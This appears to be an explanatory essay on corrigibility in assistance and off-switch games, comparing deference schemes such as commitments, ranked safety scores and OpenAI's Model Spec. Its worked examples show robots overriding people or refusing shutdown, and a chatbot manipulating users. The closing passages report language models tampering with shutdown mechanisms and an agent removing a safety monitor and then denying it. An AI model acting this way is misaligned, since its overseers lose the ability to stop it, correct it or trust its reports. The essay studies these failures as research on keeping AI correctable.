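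As the article says, the dispute seems to depend on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Both sides can accept that deference based on uncertainty is temporary. If the robot learns the right reward function, losing that deference does little harm, because the robot then overrides people only when that serves them. Russell's 99.9% describes a good outcome of learning, but it doesn't show that learning will reach that outcome. In Carey's example, one wrong sign turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

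The team reading protects the human from being overridden no better than the individual one does. Once both players know θ, the human has no private knowledge of the reward, so the best joint plan need not leave decisions to the human. If the human sometimes errs, doing so can lower the reward. A robot that knows θ may still need to hear which coffee machine the human is walking to, but it can use that information to coordinate with the human without obeying them.

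### Repeated rounds, mistakes and the cost of asking

The original result also assumes that the game lasts for one round, that the human is rational and that asking the human does not lower the reward. Garber and colleagues keep all three assumptions and still find that the best joint policy can override the human. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can remove the robot's reason to defer, even when the human knows more than the robot.

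Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the human presses the off switch whenever they dislike the current proposal. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the human presses the switch. If the robot obeys, it earns 0 from then on. But it may know of another action that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. If it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes that action next, it has a 50% chance of earning 99 and otherwise earns 0. Staying on is worth 49.5 on average, so the robot disobeys.

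A third response, "wait", solves this. If the human can use it to mean "don't do that, but stay on", they can reserve the off switch for cases where nothing the robot might do is worthwhile, and the robot has no reason to disobey. The team reading does better here because both players have to give the responses these meanings. If pointless proposals waste the human's time, this convention is part of the best joint plan. Players who each choose their best reply to the other may get stuck with a robot that treats both "wait" and the off switch as "not that one", since a human facing such a robot gains nothing by distinguishing them.

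**Human mistakes.** In the first off-switch example, the robot stopped deferring when the human's error rate passed 40%. Robots that work for longer will propose plans with many steps, which are harder to judge. Suppose the human judges each step correctly 95% of the time and misjudges the plan if they misjudge any step. Their error rate for a plan of n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 37% for nine steps and just over 40% for ten. If the stakes stay the same, the robot will defer on the nine-step plan but override the human on the ten-step one.

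If the human's error rate is fixed, a best-reply robot and a circumspect team reasoner stop deferring at the same plan length, so neither does better than the other. A simpler team reasoner, which expects the human to do their part perfectly, would defer on plans of any length. That would preserve the human's control but lower the expected reward.

Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would each defer to the human when acting alone may not defer as a group, even though they all receive the same payoff. Two such robots will also defer as a group if the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values, but they may not if one robot's action changes the value of the other's.

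**The effort of answering.** The robot could make the human's task easier by asking about one small step at a time, but this increases the number of questions. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 10. As in the earlier example of a confident robot, asking before a step is worth 0.1. If each answer takes effort worth 0.2, asking about every step avoids an expected loss of 10 but takes effort worth 20. The robot will ask about none of the steps, and on average one bad step will go ahead.

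Most people would prefer this robot to one that asks to rinse each plate. But a robot can also ask too rarely, because the value of a question depends on what the human takes it to mean. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and each question subtracts 100.

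The operator has to decide whether they would step in if asked, before knowing whether the robot will ask. An operator who infers nothing from being asked values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so they would let the robot continue. The robot foresees that asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so it doesn't ask, even when it knows that the shelf is about to collapse.

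In the best joint plan, the robot asks only when the shelf is unsound, and the operator treats the question as a warning. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that this operator would want to stop it, so the plan gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. The team reading does better here, and this time it leads to more deference. Players who start without this understanding may still reach it. Tong shows that over repeated rounds the operator can learn from outcomes or from the robot's questions.

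### Robots that are nearly corrigible

Some of these failures are milder than the word "incorrigible" suggests. In the repeated game, the robot refuses to switch itself off, but it doesn't carry out the action the human rejected. The robot with 100 small steps doesn't ask first, but it may still stop if the human tells it to. Such behaviour falls short of corrigibility but could prevent the worst outcomes. An assistant that asks only when it is really unsure may also be more useful than one that always asks.

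This defence requires the robot's uncertainty to match the evidence. A robot pauses after a rejected proposal because it treats the rejection as evidence that the proposal was bad. Carey's faulty robot can't treat it that way, so it finishes the action the human ordered it to stop. It is also unsettled how close to corrigible a robot must be. Pausing for a round limits the damage from one bad proposal, but the argument about fully updated deference applies to a robot that pauses because it expects to learn more and then act as it likes.

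## Giving the human the final say by commitment or rule

The assistant in the file-deletion game bypassed the human because it was confident, correctly, that asking would make things worse, while Carey's faulty robot was equally confident but mistaken. But people often defer for reasons other than doubt. A junior doctor who is certain of a diagnosis may still wait for a consultant to approve the treatment because that is the ward's procedure. A robot could similarly defer because it has committed to an arrangement or because its designers have ranked deference above the task.

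### A commitment the robot can't drop alone

The team reading has its own basis for deference in Tuomela's collective commitment, under which a member normally needs the group's permission to abandon the group's plan. Suppose the human and the assistant have committed themselves to a plan in which the assistant always asks before running code, and the assistant then finds that it has legacy code. An assistant that chooses afresh at each step runs the code without asking, because asking would lower the expected payoff. A committed assistant may argue that the plan is a mistake, but it keeps asking until both of them have agreed to change it. It would keep asking even if it knew θ, so its deference doesn't end when it has nothing left to learn.

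Commitments don't fit easily into an assistance game. Hakli points out that in decision theory and game theory, an agent chooses each action by its expected utility, whatever it has committed itself to. Designers could add a bonus for keeping a commitment, but a large enough gain from breaking it would outweigh the bonus, whereas a commitment is supposed to limit the agent's options. They could delete the actions that would break the commitment, but then the robot could never reconsider, and people revise their intentions when they have a special reason to. Collective commitment suggests a compromise in which an action stays off the robot's list of options until the group puts it back.

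The group itself must actually decide to drop the plan. A robot that only simulates a group, as one of Hakli's does, could conclude that "we" would want to drop the plan and then release itself from its commitment. Commitment also makes any plan the group has adopted harder to drop, even one that has the robot bypass the human.

### A role for the human alone

Taken literally, collective commitment restrains the human as well as the robot. Suppose they have agreed to replace the coffee machine, and the human has second thoughts while the robot is disconnecting the old one. Abandoning the plan requires the group's permission, which in a group of two means the other member's agreement. The human would have to consult the robot before stopping the work, and a robot that preferred the plan could refuse. This rule is sensible for two people carrying a piano downstairs, but applied to an off switch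 it would let the robot veto its own shutdown, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

The arrangement therefore needs unequal roles. The human may stop or revise the plan alone, without giving reasons, while the robot may object but has to follow the human's latest decision. Tuomela's hierarchical groups allow one member to have this authority, but designers have to add it, because a commitment to a plan doesn't determine which member should have it.

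### Whether a team would choose this role

Team reasoning might justify the role if the members compare standing arrangements instead of single decisions. In the file-deletion game, always asking earns 1 on average, and the plan with the override earns 7/4. Now suppose there is a probability q that the assistant's model contains a serious error. In that case the override plan earns −20 on average, while always asking still earns 1. Always asking is the better arrangement when

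1 > 7/4 × (1 − q) − 20q, that is, when q > 0.75/21.75 ≈ 3.4%.

A team that estimates a 5% chance of such an error should therefore adopt the rule, and the assistant should follow it even when it is confident.

The result depends on who estimates q. Carey's faulty robot gave no probability to a wrong sign, so it would have calculated that the rule was pointless. A robot with a good estimate of q could test its model, bring q down to 1%, and conclude that it no longer needed the rule. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, applied to rules instead of actions. Commitment helps because a committed robot would have to persuade the human that the rule was out of date before it stopped following the rule.

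The calculation is also a better argument for caution than for giving the human the final say. If the human misses 5% of bad actions and the robot misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, then only 0.5% of bad actions will go ahead if either of them can stop one. A team mainly worried about bad actions would therefore give both members a veto. It would need a further difference between them to justify letting only the human revise the plan. One difference is that the human knows more about θ, but this advantage shrinks as the robot learns. A more lasting difference is that all copies of a robot share the same faults, so a single error can do harm in thousands of homes at once, while the people in those homes mostly make different mistakes.

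The best reason for letting the human decide may be the one many people would give, that it is their kitchen. But that is a moral claim about one member, and team reasoning can't derive it from what is best for the pair.

### Ranking deference above the task

Designers can instead write the human's priority into the robot's objective. In an early proposal called *utility indifference*, the robot receives a compensating reward if the human switches it off, so it has no reason to resist. But Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that such a robot may also have no reason to keep the switch working.

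Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five separate scores. From the most important to the least, they are:

1. **Deference.** The robot scores 1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
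4. **Caution.** It loses points for side effects that change how well other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task reward.** This is the ordinary payoff for doing the job.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference. Task payoffs in the file-deletion game lie between −5 and 5. If an irreversible step reduces the caution score by one point, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores 46 points more for deference than acting does. Acting could gain at most 45 points elsewhere, with 24 from truthfulness, 11 from caution and 10 from the task.

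Nayebi's theorem concerns a one-round game like Garber and colleagues', except that the robot can also send messages. Every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, doesn't lie and avoids lasting side effects. Within these limits, it does the task as well as it can. The proof holds whatever each player knows, and even if the human makes mistakes. So giving the human more information can't make this robot ask less often, although it could with Garber's assistant.

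Nayebi's robot earns 1 in the file-deletion game instead of 7/4, a loss of 43%, if it can't send messages. The loss disappears when it can, because the task score gives it a reason to tell the human which kind of code it has, and the pair then earns 2. However, the truthfulness score does not require the robot to volunteer information. A robot with a mistaken task score could stay silent about a danger, or choose true statements that make a bad action look good.

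The robot also has to propose an action it believes is harmful and rely on the human to refuse, because switching itself off scores as badly as acting without permission. A team in which either member could stop the plan would not have this problem.

This is no longer a common-payoff game, because the human receives only the task reward while the robot maximises all five scores. Designers could restore a common payoff by giving the human the same five scores, but they would be assuming that the human cares more about being asked than about anything the robot could do for them.

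### Corrigible but harmful, helpful but incorrigible

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so a robot can have either without the other. In the first off-switch example, a robot that waits for a human who stops only good actions is corrigible, but the pair earns −4 on average. The earlier assistant that runs legacy code without asking helps the human but isn't corrigible.

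The ranking's usefulness therefore depends on what the human does. Nayebi shows that the robot will not do harm on average if the human stops every action they expect to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average. This does not guarantee any benefit, because a human who refused every proposal would meet the first condition and get nothing done.

These results assume the robot has the right scores. If it has learned them imperfectly, Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure grows with the errors and shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference score changes the total by 0.23, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Weights of 400, 200, 150, 100 and 1 reduce the bound to about 30%.

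The deference score depends only on what the robot does, so engineers could write it by hand and check it. This is close to the small, thoroughly tested module that Carey wanted. In a workshop version of the paper, Nayebi envisages hard-coding the scores and weights, and penalises the robot for changing them or getting the human to change them.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt specify what the robot must do instead of what it should maximise. They call its policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. *Obedience* means the robot shuts down whenever the human asks. *Vigilance* means the human asks whenever, given what they know, they expect the robot to do worse than shutdown. The robot must make sure the human can do this. *Caution* means shutting down does no harm on average. Without this last condition, a robot could escape shutdown by making itself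 indispensable, for instance by running the heating in a way that nobody else could take over.

A robot that meets these conditions never does harm on average:

1. If the human expects the robot to do worse than shutdown, they ask it to shut down and it does.
2. If they let it continue, they expect it to do at least as well as shutdown.
3. The robot therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution means that this is worth at least 0.

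Their main example is a chatbot whose users are equally likely to enjoy or dislike talking to it. A conversation is worth 1 to users who enjoy it and −1 to those who don't, and shutdown is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want.

| Chatbot's policy | User enjoys talking | User dislikes talking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't manipulate, obeys** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
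| **Manipulates, obeys** | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| **Manipulates, does the opposite** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The chatbot in the last row ignores all its users' requests but still gives every user what they want. Its average payoff is the same as that of the honest, obedient chatbot, so a designer who cares about control has to make it a separate requirement. The middle row shows why obedience isn't enough.

Carey and Everitt's model has one decision-maker, the AI system, and treats the human's request as part of the system's environment. It includes the human's payoff but leaves open what the system itself maximises, so both a robot in a common-payoff game and a robot with different goals could meet the conditions. The loss in performance is smaller when the human understands the robot better, because a human who knows little about its plans can be vigilant only by stopping it often. Carey and Everitt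 accept that designers would still need some way to measure vigilance and caution, both of which depend on what is good for the human.

### Priorities that no amount of work can outweigh

A large bonus for deference may not stop a robot from blocking a shutdown, because a long enough list of tasks can be worth more than any finite bonus. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and obeying a shutdown order is worth 25. The robot obeys if it has two tasks left, because they are worth at most 20. If it has three left, they could be worth 30, so it may block the shutdown.

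*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave leading language models of 2025 a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before they finished. Some, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes tampered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the tasks.

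An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to tell a good way of doing the task from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares two options by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and compares their value for the task only if they tie. It then obeys the instruction no matter how many tasks remain, and still does them well when nobody has asked it to stop. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, which here means that no number of small gains on tasks can add up to the value of complying.

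This is still a common-payoff game because the robot's payoff is still the human's preferences, although it is now a pair of numbers instead of one. Both readings then lead to the same deference, since disobeying an order can't be part of a best plan or anyone's best reply. The design assumes that the human would give up any amount of other value to have a shutdown instruction obeyed. But someone who pressed the switch by accident while a robot was carrying them out of a burning house would want it to keep going.

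Benavoli and colleagues reply that people can prepare for shutdown, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. They accept that strict priorities are harder to apply when outcomes are less certain. A robot with an absolute rule against killing could not drive to fetch coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown rule avoids much of this problem because the instruction is clear.

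Some of the problem remains if the robot may fail to receive the instruction. Suppose it has to deliver a parcel through a tunnel with a one in a million chance of losing contact. If it ranks the probability of compliance strictly above the task, it won't enter the tunnel. A robot using Nayebi's finite weights could treat the risk as negligible. But with a weight of 13 on switch access and 1 on the task, and no other score affected, it would also accept a 5% chance of losing contact for a task gain of 1, because the expected loss is 13 × 0.05 = 0.65, which is less than the gain.

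### Letting the human leave options unranked

Benavoli and colleagues have a different reason for wanting robots to handle *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a robot keeps asking the person who couldn't rank careers in law and music to choose one, and the person says law on Monday and music on Tuesday. A robot that assumes the person has a complete ranking will count at least one of these answers as a mistake. If it also ignores its own uncertainty about what the person wants, it will conclude that it should decide for them.

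If the human can say that the options are unranked, this mistake disappears. The players still share a payoff, but it becomes a list of values that nobody has combined into a total. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, no other choice is better than deferring in every respect, even for a robot that is certain what the human wants. This doesn't prove that the robot must defer, because acting alone may also be unranked against deferring. And if the human really does make mistakes, a robot that is certain of their preferences still has reason not to defer. Incomplete preferences therefore keep people from looking more mistaken than they are, but don't give them the final say. A drawback is that the robot will sometimes do nothing, because it can't rank its options either.

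### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers now write similar priorities in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI organised the new version, published on 29 October 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it wants models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

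日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a new principle on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the Spec, must remain corrigible, which means cooperating when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. The principle has the highest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. OpenAI's reason is that GPT's judgement can be wrong even when GPT is confident, so it should not take precedence over the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it. GPT can object through legitimate channels, but may not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction.

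This deference applies even when the model is confident, whereas deference in the off-switch game depends on the robot's uncertainty. It is closer to the standing arrangement among fallible members, but with an unequal role for the human. The Spec also divides that role, which an assistance game gives to one human. A user directs the work but can't order GPT to resist a shutdown by the people who oversee it.

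The wording on intent fits the individual reading better than the team reading. OpenAI describes GPT as helping people to pursue what matters to them, not as forming a plan with them and doing its part. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *our approach to the model spec*, calls benefiting humanity the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow a chain of command instead. The Spec therefore makes GPT a servant, but not one that simply maximises its estimate of the human's reward. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should help users to reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

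In one of the Spec's examples, a user has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a chocolate cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both placing the order immediately and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The earlier commitment gives GPT a reason to consult the user, but the user can still change the plan without GPT's agreement.

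OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.
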